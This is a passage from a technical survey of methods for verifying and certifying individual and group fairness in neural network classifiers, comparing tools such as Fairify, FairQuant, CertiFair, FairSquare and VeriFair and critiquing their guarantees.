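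The additional pruning in step 4 is not proven to be sound. Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and identifies the neurons that never become active. Of these, it removes the ones whose recorded values are small compared with those of other neurons in the same layer. A neuron that is active for one applicant in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of staying inactive in all 1,000 runs. If Fairify removes it, any certificate applies to the pruned network, which may decide differently about that applicant than the original network does.

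Biswas and Rajan reply that developers can deploy the pruned network instead of the original, and report that pruning caused no loss of accuracy. The certificate would then apply to the network in use. However, Fairify prunes the network separately for each piece, so the developer would have to keep every pruned version and send each application to the right one. The guarantee would still hold as long as two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute always fall in the same piece.

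The reply doesn't help an auditor examining decisions the original network has already made. Equal accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because two equally accurate networks can still disagree about particular people.

The 19 violations in the main experiment do not depend on this pruning. It produced answers for only 48 pieces. Each of the 19 networks had more pieces with violations than answers from step 4, so at least one violation in each must have come from sound pruning alone.

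### Complete verifiers on smaller networks

CertiFair, from Khedr and Shoukry, gives the double network to PeregriNN, a sound and complete neural network verifier that works by refining a relaxation. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 each for German Credit. Khedr and Shoukry chose these sizes because they gave the best test accuracy, which suggests that models for this kind of data can be small enough for exact methods.

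CertiFair splits the domain into one piece for each combination of categorical values and reports the share of pieces without a bias instance. When only the protected attribute could vary, the share for ordinarily trained networks was 1.77 per cent on Adult, 14.81 per cent on German Credit, 34.16 per cent on law school data and 47.22 per cent on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. Training for fairness raised all four shares, and the verifier then certified the COMPAS network over its whole domain.

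Khedr and Shoukry call the time needed to train and certify these networks "very reasonable", and the longest training run took less than 20 minutes. But they warn that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of categorical features. The percentages for German Credit are all multiples of 1/81, so that experiment probably had only 81 pieces.

They also compared global fairness with local fairness around the training examples. For one Adult network, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.03, PeregriNN found no violation near any training example, so an audit of the people in the training data would have found nothing wrong. On the whole domain, PeregriNN could certify only 66 per cent of the pieces.

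*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* applies another exact solver, Marabou, to double networks, each built from an original with up to 50 neurons. It counts a difference in treatment as a violation only if the network's confidence in one of the two decisions exceeds a threshold. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 covers almost everyone.

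| Dataset | Protected attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Certified | 10 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Certified | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Violation | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Violation | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Violation | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Certified | 171 min |

The German Credit certificates were quick to compute, but the network may have been an easy case. Its accuracy was 71 per cent, about what a lender would get by approving everyone, and a network that approves almost everyone has few decisions that could flip.

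These certificates also apply only at confidence levels slightly above the stated thresholds. Marabou cannot represent the function that computes confidence, so the verifier approximates it with straight line segments, with an error of up to 0.005. By the paper's theorem, a certificate for the approximate network at a threshold t holds for the real one only above t + 0.01, or higher with more than two classes. For German Credit, this excludes only applicants very close to the cutoff. For COMPAS, if Marabou received 0.999 as the threshold, the certificate covers nobody, because confidence cannot exceed 1.

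### Newer solvers on Fairify's networks

Akash and colleagues tested a mixed-integer solver on 20 of Fairify's networks as part of a tool called HyFair. It usually found its first violation much sooner than Fairify did. On an Adult network with only ten neurons, it took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 12.7 for Fairify. Plain Z3 had failed to settle the same network in 30 hours, so the failure of Biswas and Rajan's baseline was probably due in large part to the choice of solver.

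However, the two tools may not have been using the same definition of a violation. HyFair counts a pair as a violation if the scores differ by more than 0.05, even if both applicants get the same decision. It does not count a pair with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, although the two applicants get different decisions.

This may explain a conflict over two of the bank networks, which Akash and colleagues describe as certified even though Fairify found violations in both. Alternatively, the solver may have reached its 100-second limit without finding a violation, and they may have treated that as a certificate. The published formula is also flawed because it compares the largest output of one copy with the largest output of the other. If a network has one output per class, and the outputs change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the largest is 0.8 both times, so the formula would register no difference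 even though the decision has reversed. An auditor could run Fairify's bias instances through the networks to check whether the decisions really change.

Huang and colleagues' concolic testing tool runs a network on an actual input, records which neurons are active, and uses a solver to search for another input that would produce a different pattern. Starting from 1,500 data records per network, the tool found violations in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks, including five of the six that Fairify's main experiment had left undecided. Two of those five searches took longer than Fairify's 30 minutes, and the tool divided the work among 30 parallel processes.

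Together, the two tools found bias in 24 of the 25 networks, so at most one is fair. The benchmark can therefore be used to measure how well a verifier finds violations, but hardly how well it certifies whole networks. The remaining network, the German Credit one with 138 neurons, has an accuracy of 69 per cent, so it too may approve nearly everyone.

### Certifying networks that are fair by design

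To test certification, Huang and colleagues made five fair networks by setting every weight on age to zero in the German Credit models. They used PyFair, a version of their tool that searches a double network. It can certify a model by working through every possible pattern of active neurons. They treated any run that stopped early as inconclusive.

All five networks were fair, which was immediately clear from their weights. With a limit of 1,800 seconds, PyFair certified two of them. It took 40 seconds on one with 24 neurons and 1,798 seconds on one with 23. It timed out on the three larger networks, which had 64 to 138 neurons.

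Finding bias in the original versions was often much quicker. PyFair found a violation involving age and sex in the 23-neuron network in 11 seconds. It took 171 seconds for the 114-neuron network, whose fair version it could not certify in half an hour. For the 64-neuron network, however, the search lasted more than 11 hours. A search for bias can stop at the first pair that violates fairness, while certifying a network requires ruling out every pair. An exact verifier with a deadline is therefore likely to report bias in many unfair networks and "undecided" for most fair ones, unless they are very small.

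The two-copy formula makes certification harder than it needs to be, because the solver treats matching neurons as separate even when they always have the same value. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the difference between each pair of matching neurons. If the weights on age are zero, the difference is 0 in the first layer and stays 0 in every later layer, so this method would certify all five networks immediately.

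When the differences are not zero, Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, splits the problem according to whether a difference is positive or negative. If one neuron's weighted sum exceeds its counterpart's by d, its output exceeds the counterpart's by between 0 and d. Splitting does not remove this range, so SABRE is incomplete. On 817 global robustness problems, it settled more of them than methods that split individual neurons. Fukuda and colleagues did not test it on fairness. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also reports large improvements from tracking differences.

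## Experiments with over-approximation: certifying part of the input domain

Exact solvers found bias in almost every network tested. But the verdict "biased" is the same whether a network treats one applicant in a billion unfairly or one in three. Some incomplete verifiers provide more information by dividing the input domain into pieces, certifying as many as they can, and reporting the certified rate, which is the share of the domain proved free of violations.

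### Interval bounds for two groups

Kim and colleagues built FairQuant to compute this rate when only the protected attribute may change. For each piece of the domain, FairQuant bounds the network's score twice, once with the protected attribute set to 0 and once with it set to 1. It uses symbolic intervals, which keep each limit as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. It then compares the two ranges with the cutoff, which is 0:

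- If both ranges lie above 0, or both lie below it, everyone in the piece gets the same decision, so the piece is fair.
- If one range lies above 0 and the other below it, the decision flips for every pair, so the piece is unfair.
- In all other cases, the piece is undecided.

FairQuant halves each undecided piece and checks each half. To choose which feature to split, it estimates how strongly each feature affects the score, averages the estimate over the two groups, and multiplies the average by the width of the feature's range. It picks the one with the largest product.

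Once a piece has come from 15 successive splits, FairQuant also tests up to ten random pairs in it. If it finds a bias instance, it stops splitting that piece and leaves it undecided. It also leaves undecided any piece that is still unresolved after 20 splits, when the piece covers about a millionth of the domain.

The rates are reliable even when FairQuant stops early. Each computed range contains every score that the network can produce in that piece, so every pair in a "fair" piece is fair and every pair in an "unfair" piece is biased. The pieces do not overlap, so FairQuant can add up their shares:

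certified rate ≤ true share of fair pairs ≤ 1 − falsified rate.

The falsified rate is the total share of the unfair pieces, and the undecided rate is the gap between the two limits.

### The hiring network

Kim and colleagues work through the toy hiring network described earlier. Let s be the interview score, from 1 to 5, and e the years of experience, from 0 to 5. Let a be 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. The network computes

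0.2 × ReLU(2s + 0.5a + 1.2e) − ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7a + 0.4e)

and recommends the applicant if the result is positive.

On the whole domain, the first ReLU is always active, but the second can be active or inactive, so FairQuant has to enclose the second between two lines. It gets an output range of −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include 0, so FairQuant leaves the network undecided.

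One more interview point raises the output by up to 0.6, and the interview score can vary by 4 points, which gives a product of 2.4. One more year of experience raises the output by up to 0.24, and experience can vary by 5 years, which gives 1.2. FairQuant splits the interview score because its product is larger.

| Interview scores | Pairs | Result | Certified so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30 | Undecided | 0% |
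| 4 and 5 | 12 | Fair | 40% |
| 3 | 6 | Fair | 60% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | Undecided | 60% |

For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men, so the network recommends everyone.

The domain is small enough to check the remaining 12 pairs by hand. With an interview score of 1, the network recommends women with up to three years' experience but not the matching men. With a score of 2, it does the same for four and five years' experience. Six pairs are therefore biased and 24, or 80 per cent, are fair, so the certified rate of 60 per cent is a correct lower bound.

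If FairQuant kept splitting until each piece held one pair, it would certify the full 80 per cent but falsify only five of the six biased pairs. It would miss the sixth because a man with an interview score of 1 and no experience gets an output of exactly 0, and the rule for "unfair" requires a range strictly below 0.

### FairQuant, Fairify and α,β-CROWN

Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven they trained on the COMPAS data, four of which were larger than any of Fairify's. The protected attribute was age for the bank and German Credit networks, sex for Adult, and race for COMPAS. Each tool had 30 minutes per network on a computer with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory.

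| Dataset | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| COMPAS | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0.01–101 s |

FairQuant certified more of the domain than Fairify on every network, usually in seconds, while Fairify ran for half an hour on most of them. Part of the difference comes from what the tools do after finding a bias instance. Fairify divides the domain in advance and moves on as soon as it finds one bias instance in a piece, even if almost every other pair there is fair. FairQuant keeps dividing the piece and can certify most of it. On the bank network with 18 neurons, Fairify found a bias instance in 155 of its 510 pieces and certified 69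 per cent of the domain, while FairQuant certified 96 per cent.

FairQuant also found bias in all 32 networks in Fairify's benchmark, while Fairify found it in 20. The 32 include the large German Credit network in which neither Fairify nor Huang and colleagues' testing tool had found any bias. FairQuant found nine instances there in 1.24 seconds, but it tested for age bias, whereas Fairify's original experiment had tested for sex bias.

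The falsified rate was 0 for all 25 of Fairify's networks, even though FairQuant found up to 71,012 bias instances in a single network. The rate can be 0 for a biased network because a piece counts as falsified only if every pair in it is biased, and FairQuant stops dividing a piece once sampling has found one bias instance.

The largest COMPAS network has 10,000 hidden neurons, but the input domain seems to contain only 625 pairs, because in all seven results the falsified rate is the number of bias instances multiplied by 0.16 per cent, or 1/625. An auditor could run even this network on all of them, probably in less than the 101 seconds that FairQuant took. Fairify ran out of memory on the two largest networks, but its limit was 4 gigabytes, which is little for a solver. The COMPAS results show that interval analysis takes little computation on wide networks, but they do not show that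 it works on wide networks with many inputs.

In a brief comparison, Kim and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the double network described earlier, over the whole input domain at once, and it found bias instances within seconds. They count it as ineffective because it then stops and gives no rate. An auditor could instead run it on one piece of the domain at a time, as Khedr and Shoukry did with PeregriNN, and add up the certified pieces. Kim and colleagues report no figures for this approach.

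### Fair pairs near the cutoff

Even an unbiased network can have a low certified rate, because FairQuant bounds the two groups separately and can certify a piece only if everyone in it gets the same decision. A piece that contains both approved and refused applicants stays undecided, even if the network ignores the protected attribute. When some feature varies continuously and can move the score across the cutoff, at least one such piece remains, so FairQuant cannot certify the whole domain.

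With many features, these pieces can add up to a large share of the domain. An application in the German Credit data has 19 unprotected features, so 20 splits allow about one per feature. The cutoff can then pass through a large share of the pieces. The results for the five German Credit networks fit this explanation:

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.7% | 32.7% | 67.3% |
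| 100 | 74.7% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| 9 | 75.3% | 58.4% | 41.6% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 124 | 69.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The two networks with nearly perfect certified rates are only about as accurate as a lender who approved everyone, so they may approve almost everyone. The three more accurate networks have much lower certified rates. Ranking the five by certified rate would put the networks that distinguish least between applicants at the top.

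A verifier that tracks the difference between the two scores, like Fukuda and colleagues' SABRE, could certify such a piece if the protected attribute had no effect there.

### Bounds on the largest difference

A verifier can also give a partial answer by covering every pair of similar people but proving less about each pair. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) computes an upper limit on how far the network's predicted probabilities can differ between any two similar people. If the limit is 0.2, the predicted probabilities for any similar pair in the domain differ by at most 20 percentage points.

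Their definition of similarity also lets unprotected features vary. It uses a distance learned from data, which gives little weight to differences in features closely correlated with sex or race. Two people can therefore count as similar even if they differ in both sex and a feature correlated with it.

Benussi and colleagues turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which can encode ReLU neurons exactly but not a sigmoid. Fairify can ignore the final sigmoid, but Benussi and colleagues cannot, because the difference between two probabilities depends on the sigmoid's shape. They therefore enclose the sigmoid between two chains of straight lines. They divide its input range with a grid so that the curve bends in only one direction within each interval. The line joining the curve's endpoints in that interval then bounds it on one side, and the tangent at the midpoint bounds it on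 the other.

A finer grid brings the two chains closer together, and the error provably shrinks to zero as the number of grid points grows. With 32 points, the largest error was about 0.00001 for inputs between −5 and 5. Refining the grid adds variables to the program, which can take exponential time to solve, but it doesn't split the input domain.

The solver improves its upper limit as it runs, so the auditor can stop it at any time and still have a valid certificate. It also reports a lower limit, but that is a limit on the relaxed problem's maximum and does not prove that two real applicants differ by that much. (The paper's main theorem makes a similar slip. It takes the real network's outputs at the relaxed solution, which can only give a lower limit on the true maximum. The certificate has to use the relaxed maximum itself.)

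The main experiments used networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons and allowed the solver 180 seconds for each certificate. Although the networks did not receive the protected attributes as inputs, the certified upper limit on the difference in outputs exceeded 0.5 for every network at a distance threshold of 0.25. This shows only that the verifier could not rule out a difference that large, so it does not establish Benussi and colleagues' conclusion that two people within that distance could get different decisions.

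Decisions can still differ when the limit is small, so the method suits prices and risk scores better than yes-or-no decisions.

Libra, an earlier verifier published by Urban and colleagues in 2020, also gives global certificates. It analyses the network with abstract domains such as intervals, which represent many inputs at once. According to Kim and colleagues, its preliminary analysis takes several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons, even on several processors. Benussi and colleagues say it is not an anytime method, so an auditor cannot stop it early and keep a bound on the whole domain.

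### Certificates centred on the data

Other methods gain speed by certifying only people in a dataset, or people who resemble them. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023) bounds a network's average violation of individual fairness. A person's violation is the largest difference in predicted probability between that person and anyone similar. The bound holds for the data and for every distribution within Wasserstein distance γ of it. This distance measures how far people's features have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

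Wicker and colleagues bound one person's violation by drawing a box that contains everyone similar to them and propagating intervals through the network, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice. They enlarge the boxes to allow for changes in the population, then look for the enlargements that give the highest average violation within the limit γ. The problem is quasi-convex, so they can approximate the global optimum with a bounded error. They need the global optimum because a local one would not be a safe upper limit.

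The guarantee concerns an average, so serious individual cases can go unnoticed. On census income data, the strictest training method brought the certified average down to 0.042. With that average, the probability could still change from 0 to 1 for 4 per cent of people.

The certificates also depend on a sample of 1,000 people. The paper gives a formula for the resulting error, which is about 0.043 at 95 per cent confidence, as large as the certified average. The certificates are proofs for those 1,000 people and nearby distributions, but extending them to the whole population requires statistical inference.

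FairNNV, a verifier in the NNV3 toolbox, issues a separate certificate for each person. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested FairNNV on two small networks for the Adult data, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with a single hidden layer of 50. The table gives the share of tested people whom FairNNV certified and the average time per person. The tolerance is how much the unprotected features may also vary.

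| Tolerance | 16 + 8 neurons | Time | 50 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.78 s | 87% | 0.72 s |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 s | 86% | 2.64 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 s | 71% | 21.75 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 s | 27% | 98.70 s |

At a tolerance of 0, an auditor could settle each case just by running the network. FairNNV is more useful at higher tolerances, where each person has infinitely many similar counterparts. But the score does not distinguish people with a proven violation from people for whom FairNNV's result is inconclusive. The fall to between 22 and 27 per cent may therefore reflect real differences in treatment, loose bounds or both.

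| Method | What a certificate covers | Global? |
|---|---|---|
| FairQuant | Every pair in the certified pieces | Yes, with a known share left undecided |
| Benussi and colleagues | The largest difference between any two similar people | Yes |
| Libra | Changes to the protected attribute anywhere in the domain | Yes |
| Wicker and colleagues | The average violation near the data | No |
| FairNNV | One tested person and everyone similar | No |

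### Training models that are easier to certify

Verifying a model does not make it fairer, so several groups have tried to build the guarantee into training. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) divides the work between three parties. A regulator defines which applicants count as similar, such as those who have close incomes and match in every category except race. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that converts each application into a list of numbers, so that similar applicants get lists that are close together. A data consumer, such as a lender, trains a classifier on those lists.

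For each applicant, the producer uses a mixed-integer solver to find a radius ε that covers the encodings of all similar people. The consumer, here a lender, then proves that the classifier gives the same decision everywhere within that radius. This turns a fairness question into an ordinary local robustness question. The lender does not need to see the regulator's rule or the original application. The method increased the number of certified people by up to 72.6 per cent compared with standard training. Its certificates are local, so each new applicant needs a new one.

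Benussi et al. and Wicker et al. add their own bounds to the training objective. Compared with removing the protected attributes, Benussi et al.'s training lowered the certified limit by an average factor of 78,598 for networks with more than one hidden layer. Training took about three hours per network, and balanced accuracy rose slightly. Wicker et al.'s method is much faster, but its strictest version reduced accuracy on the census income data from 82.0 to 72.5 per cent.

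Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to avoid verifying the trained model. They start with a network with random weights close to zero and use Fairify to certify it. This succeeded on all six datasets and took between 2 and 38 minutes, whereas Fairify had certified none of its 25 trained networks. They then train the network while randomly changing the protected attribute in the training records. They choose the probability of a change so that the updates that could introduce bias cancel out on average.

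Their theorem is that a fair network is "expected to be" fair after one such update. A later proposition strengthens this to a guarantee, which does not follow, because updates that cancel on average need not cancel in any one run. The proof also relies on equal scores, but Fairify certifies only equal decisions.

For example, suppose a lender scores applicants with wx + va + b, where x is years in the current job, from 1 to 5, and the protected attribute a is −1 or 1. If w, v and b all start at 0.00005, every score is positive and the lender approves everyone, so a verifier certifies the model. Suppose training then raises w to 1, lowers b to −3 and leaves v unchanged. The gradients meet the paper's conditions exactly, because those for w and b do not depend on a, and those for v cancel out between the groups. But the score is now x − 3 + 0.00005a, so changing a flips the decision for anyone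 within 0.00005 of three years in the job. Such a person exists if x can take any value between 1 and 5.

Zhang and Sun tested their trained networks by changing the protected attribute for each person in the test data, instead of running a verifier. They then compared their networks with ones trained by other methods. The following figures are simple averages over their nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

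| Training method | Test people treated fairly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| Ruoss and colleagues | 94.5% | 79.9% |
| Benussi and colleagues | 94.2% | 75.3% |
| Wicker and colleagues | 98.9% | 76.2% |
| Zhang and Sun | 100% | 80.2% |

Zhang and Sun's networks had no violations in any test set and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Training on the Adult data took only 2 per cent longer than usual. The test results are good evidence that violations are rare among people like those in the data, but they are not a proof. The comparison also favours their method, because Benussi and colleagues and Wicker and colleagues train against a broader definition of similarity, in which other features may change too.

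A developer can satisfy the definition in this test over the whole domain by leaving the protected attribute out of the model's inputs. Elaborate training methods are worth using mainly when the definition also covers small differences in other features, or features that indirectly reveal the protected attribute.

### Repairing a biased model

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* starts with a biased model. Its method, ProF, takes a set of applicants whom the model treats unfairly and changes the weights until each gets the same decision as all similar applicants.

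ProF first uses gradient descent to adjust every layer except the last, narrowing the range of values that similar people produce. This reduces bias but does not prove that the model is fair. ProF then uses a mixed-integer solver to find the smallest change to the last layer that puts each applicant and everyone similar to them on the same side of the cutoff.

ProF uses linear bounds because looser bounds would force it to make larger changes. In the paper's example, the last layer computes 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and the repair has to keep this from falling below 0. Interval bounds allow h₁ and h₂ to reach 14 each, for a sum of 28, so both weights have to shrink from 0.1 to 0.036. Linear bounds limit the sum to 19.6, so weights of 0.051 are enough. The true maximum of the sum is 16, which would allow weights of 0.0625.

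The solver can always find some repair, because it can set the last layer's weights to 0 and give everyone the same decision. To avoid such useless repairs, ProF changes the last layer as little as possible and trains the earlier layers to remain accurate on a small set of training data.

The proof covers only the applicants in the repair set and people similar to them. For everyone else, the evidence is experimental. The paper reports that ProF removed 95.93 per cent of the unfairness on full datasets and 93.16 per cent on the whole input space, while the best earlier method removed 71.44 and 72.67 per cent. The paper's introduction calls ProF's figures averages, but its abstract calls them maximums.

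### Uniform weights and real applicants

A certified rate normally weights every possible input equally, but real applicants are not spread evenly over the domain. In the hiring example, FairQuant certified interview scores of 3, 4 and 5, which make up 60 per cent of the domain. If only a tenth of real applicants score 3 or more, the certificate covers only that tenth.

The mismatch can be extreme when there are many features. The German Credit domain contains more than 435 trillion possible applicants, while the dataset contains 1,000. For the largest of the five networks, FairQuant left only 0.19 per cent of the domain undecided, but that is more than 800 billion possible applicants, who could include all 1,000 in the dataset.

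Conversely, a certified rate of 20 per cent might cover every real applicant if the undecided pieces contain only people who could not exist. Wicker and colleagues object that global fairness includes such people, for example a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan.

The rate also depends on where the auditor sets the limits of the domain. Suppose a lender is biased only against people with incomes between 40,000 and 50,000. If the domain runs from 0 to 100,000, 90 per cent of it is fair. If the auditor extends it to 1,000,000, the figure rises to 99 per cent, although the lender's decisions are the same. Kim and colleagues suggest that a certified rate could show that a model meets a requirement, such as fairness for at least 80 per cent of inputs. Such a requirement would have to fix the domain as well as the percentage.

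An auditor could instead count how many past applicants fall in certified pieces. But if only the protected attribute may change, it is more direct to run the model on each applicant with every value of that attribute, which also leaves no case undecided. The certified pieces become useful for future applicants, but using them this way requires an estimate of who will apply.

*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) describes a method that includes such an estimate. The method fixes the features that define each group, analyzes the network to find the regions of the domain in which it accepts members of that group, and works out where the two groups' regions overlap. It then weights the results by the probability distribution of the other features within each group, so the final figure is only as accurate as those distributions.

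Kim and colleagues note that FairQuant could also use unequal weights. The weights don't affect which pieces are fair, so an auditor who keeps the list of certified pieces can recalculate the rate whenever the lender's customers change, without running the verifier again.

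## Statistical guarantees from sampling

A certified rate is a proven lower bound on the share of the domain that a model treats fairly. An auditor can also estimate that share by running the model on randomly chosen pairs of inputs. The resulting guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong, and it puts an upper bound on how common violations are without ruling them out.

### What a run of clean tests proves

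Suppose a fraction p of all pairs are bias instances and the auditor tests n pairs, each drawn independently at random. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 50,000 random tests find no bias, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 6 in 100,000 pairs are biased. Among a billion pairs, up to about 60,000 could still be biased. A verifier's bias instance for a credit model was therefore compatible with the 50,000 random tests that found nothing wrong with the model in 2020.

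The 95 per cent confidence level means that if an auditor tested many models whose violation rates all exceeded the limit, at most 5 per cent of them would pass. The probability that a model that passed is below the limit may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how common models that exceed the limit are.

To cut the chance of error from 5 per cent to one in ten billion, the auditor replaces the bound 3/n on the violation rate with 23/n, so reaching the same bound takes fewer than eight times as many tests. Halving the bound doubles the number of tests needed. Showing that fewer than one pair in a billion is biased, with a 5 per cent chance of error, takes three billion random tests. If the domain has only a billion pairs, testing them all is quicker and gives a proof.

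The limit applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled from. A random sample of real applications is usually more useful than a uniform one, but only while future applicants resemble past ones.

### FairSquare's exact bounds

Rare violations matter less for group fairness, because they barely change a group's overall rate. One common definition requires the hiring rate for a minority to be at least some fraction, such as 80 or 85 per cent, of the rate for the majority. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, which verifies such properties. FairSquare needs white-box access to the model, and it also needs a population model, a small program that generates random applicants.

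In their example, applicants' college rank averages 25, with a standard deviation of 10, and a lower number is better. Years of experience average 10, with a standard deviation of 5. The population model adds 5 to the college rank of minority applicants. The employer's program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose experience minus college rank exceeds −5. The program does not use ethnicity, but it hires about 19 per cent of the majority and 9 per cent of the minority, a ratio of roughly 0.48. If the program multiplies experience by five before subtracting the rank, the rates become about 87 and 82 per cent. The ratio is then 0.95, above the example's threshold of 0.9.

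FairSquare calculates lower and upper limits on these rates instead of estimating them by sampling. It treats each possible applicant as a point in space and writes the set of hired minority applicants, for example, as a formula. An SMT solver then searches for boxes that lie wholly inside this set. The probability of a box is easy to calculate because it is the product of one probability for each feature. Adding up the probabilities of boxes that do not overlap gives a lower limit on the probability of the whole set. Doing the same for everyone outside the set gives an upper limit.

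The limits approach the true probability as FairSquare adds boxes. It stops when the limits show which side of the threshold the ratio is on, or when time runs out. In an earlier paper on the tool, *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) point out that the boxes can serve as a certificate. Another party can check that each box lies in the right region and add up the probabilities again.

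The 2017 experiment combined 13 small income classifiers with three population models. With a threshold of 0.85 and a limit of 900 seconds for each stage, FairSquare proved 21 of the 39 combinations fair and 11 unfair, and left seven undecided. For one linear model, it had narrowed the ratio only to between 0.02 and 35.3 when it ran out of time.

The result often depended on the population model. FairSquare proved a four-condition decision tree fair when the features were independent of one another, and unfair under both models in which they were correlated. None of the decision trees used sex as an input. Even when the calculation is exact, a certificate of group fairness is therefore only as reliable as the population model.

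### VeriFair's sampling

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) replaces the boxes with random samples. Its tool, VeriFair, draws applicants from each group, runs the model on them and records each group's approval rate. It needs only black-box access to the model.

Suppose VeriFair observes approval rates of 45 per cent for the minority and 50 per cent for the majority, and each estimate is accurate to within 4 percentage points. The true ratio could be as low as 0.41/0.54, or 0.76, so VeriFair cannot yet certify that it is at least 0.8. Once the estimates are accurate to within 2 points, the ratio must be at least 0.43/0.52, or 0.83, and VeriFair can stop sampling.

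Stopping as soon as the answer looks clear creates a statistical problem. An ordinary 95 per cent margin of error assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks after every sample has many chances to be misled, and the total risk can rise well above 5 per cent. VeriFair therefore uses a wider margin that remains valid whenever the tool stops. After n samples, with an allowed error probability δ, it is

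ε = √[(0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) ln(24/δ)) / n].

For 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, this gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for a fixed sample size, gives 1.4 points.

When VeriFair stops, the chance that its answer is wrong is at most Δ, which the user chooses. Bastani and colleagues set Δ to one in ten billion and ran VeriFair and FairSquare on the 39 FairSquare problems. VeriFair solved all of them, each in under 200 seconds. FairSquare solved 35 in this comparison and was faster than VeriFair on nine.

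They also tested a network that recognises drawings of dogs, using sketches from two other networks, one imitating drawings by Americans and the other imitating drawings by people elsewhere. The networks had about 16 million parameters, while the largest in the FairSquare problems had 37 parameters. The classifier recognised the non-American sketches about 59 per cent as often as the American ones, and VeriFair needed 28,000 samples and about ten minutes to conclude that this ratio failed a threshold of 0.85. Allowing an error probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in ten billion halved the number of samples.

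Like the refinement methods described earlier, neither tool can be expected to finish if the true ratio lies exactly on the threshold. Albarghouthi and colleagues call their method sound and complete, but it is complete only when the true ratio differs from the threshold. A small difference also slows VeriFair, because halving the margin of error requires about four times as many samples. On the sketch classifier, VeriFair took 84 hours with a threshold of 0.60 and had not finished after 96 hours with a threshold of 0.59.

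The same difficulty prevents VeriFair from certifying individual fairness outright. Bastani and colleagues suggest testing whether at least a fraction 1 − c of random pairs satisfy the fairness condition. If c is 0, a perfectly fair model lies exactly on the threshold, so VeriFair could reject a biased model but never certify a fair one. Their version also draws the two people in each pair independently, so they are rarely similar. An auditor would learn more by drawing one applicant and changing only the protected attribute.

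Sampling can also estimate the ratio itself, as in *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023), but the sampling program used there gives no statistical bound on its error.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to certify the local robustness of a modified version of the model. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) constructs a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an input x, g adds random Gaussian noise to x many times and returns the class that f chooses most often.

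If f chooses that class for at least a fraction p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then g gives the same answer for every input within distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A small change to x moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the majority if the majority is large enough. For example, if σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7 per cent, R is 0.5.

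The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates a lower limit from samples. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate, which allows up to one false certificate per 1,000 images on average. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower limit on p stays below 1, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

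If the lower limit is one half or less, the method abstains. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that leaving abstentions out of the results would overstate the guarantee.

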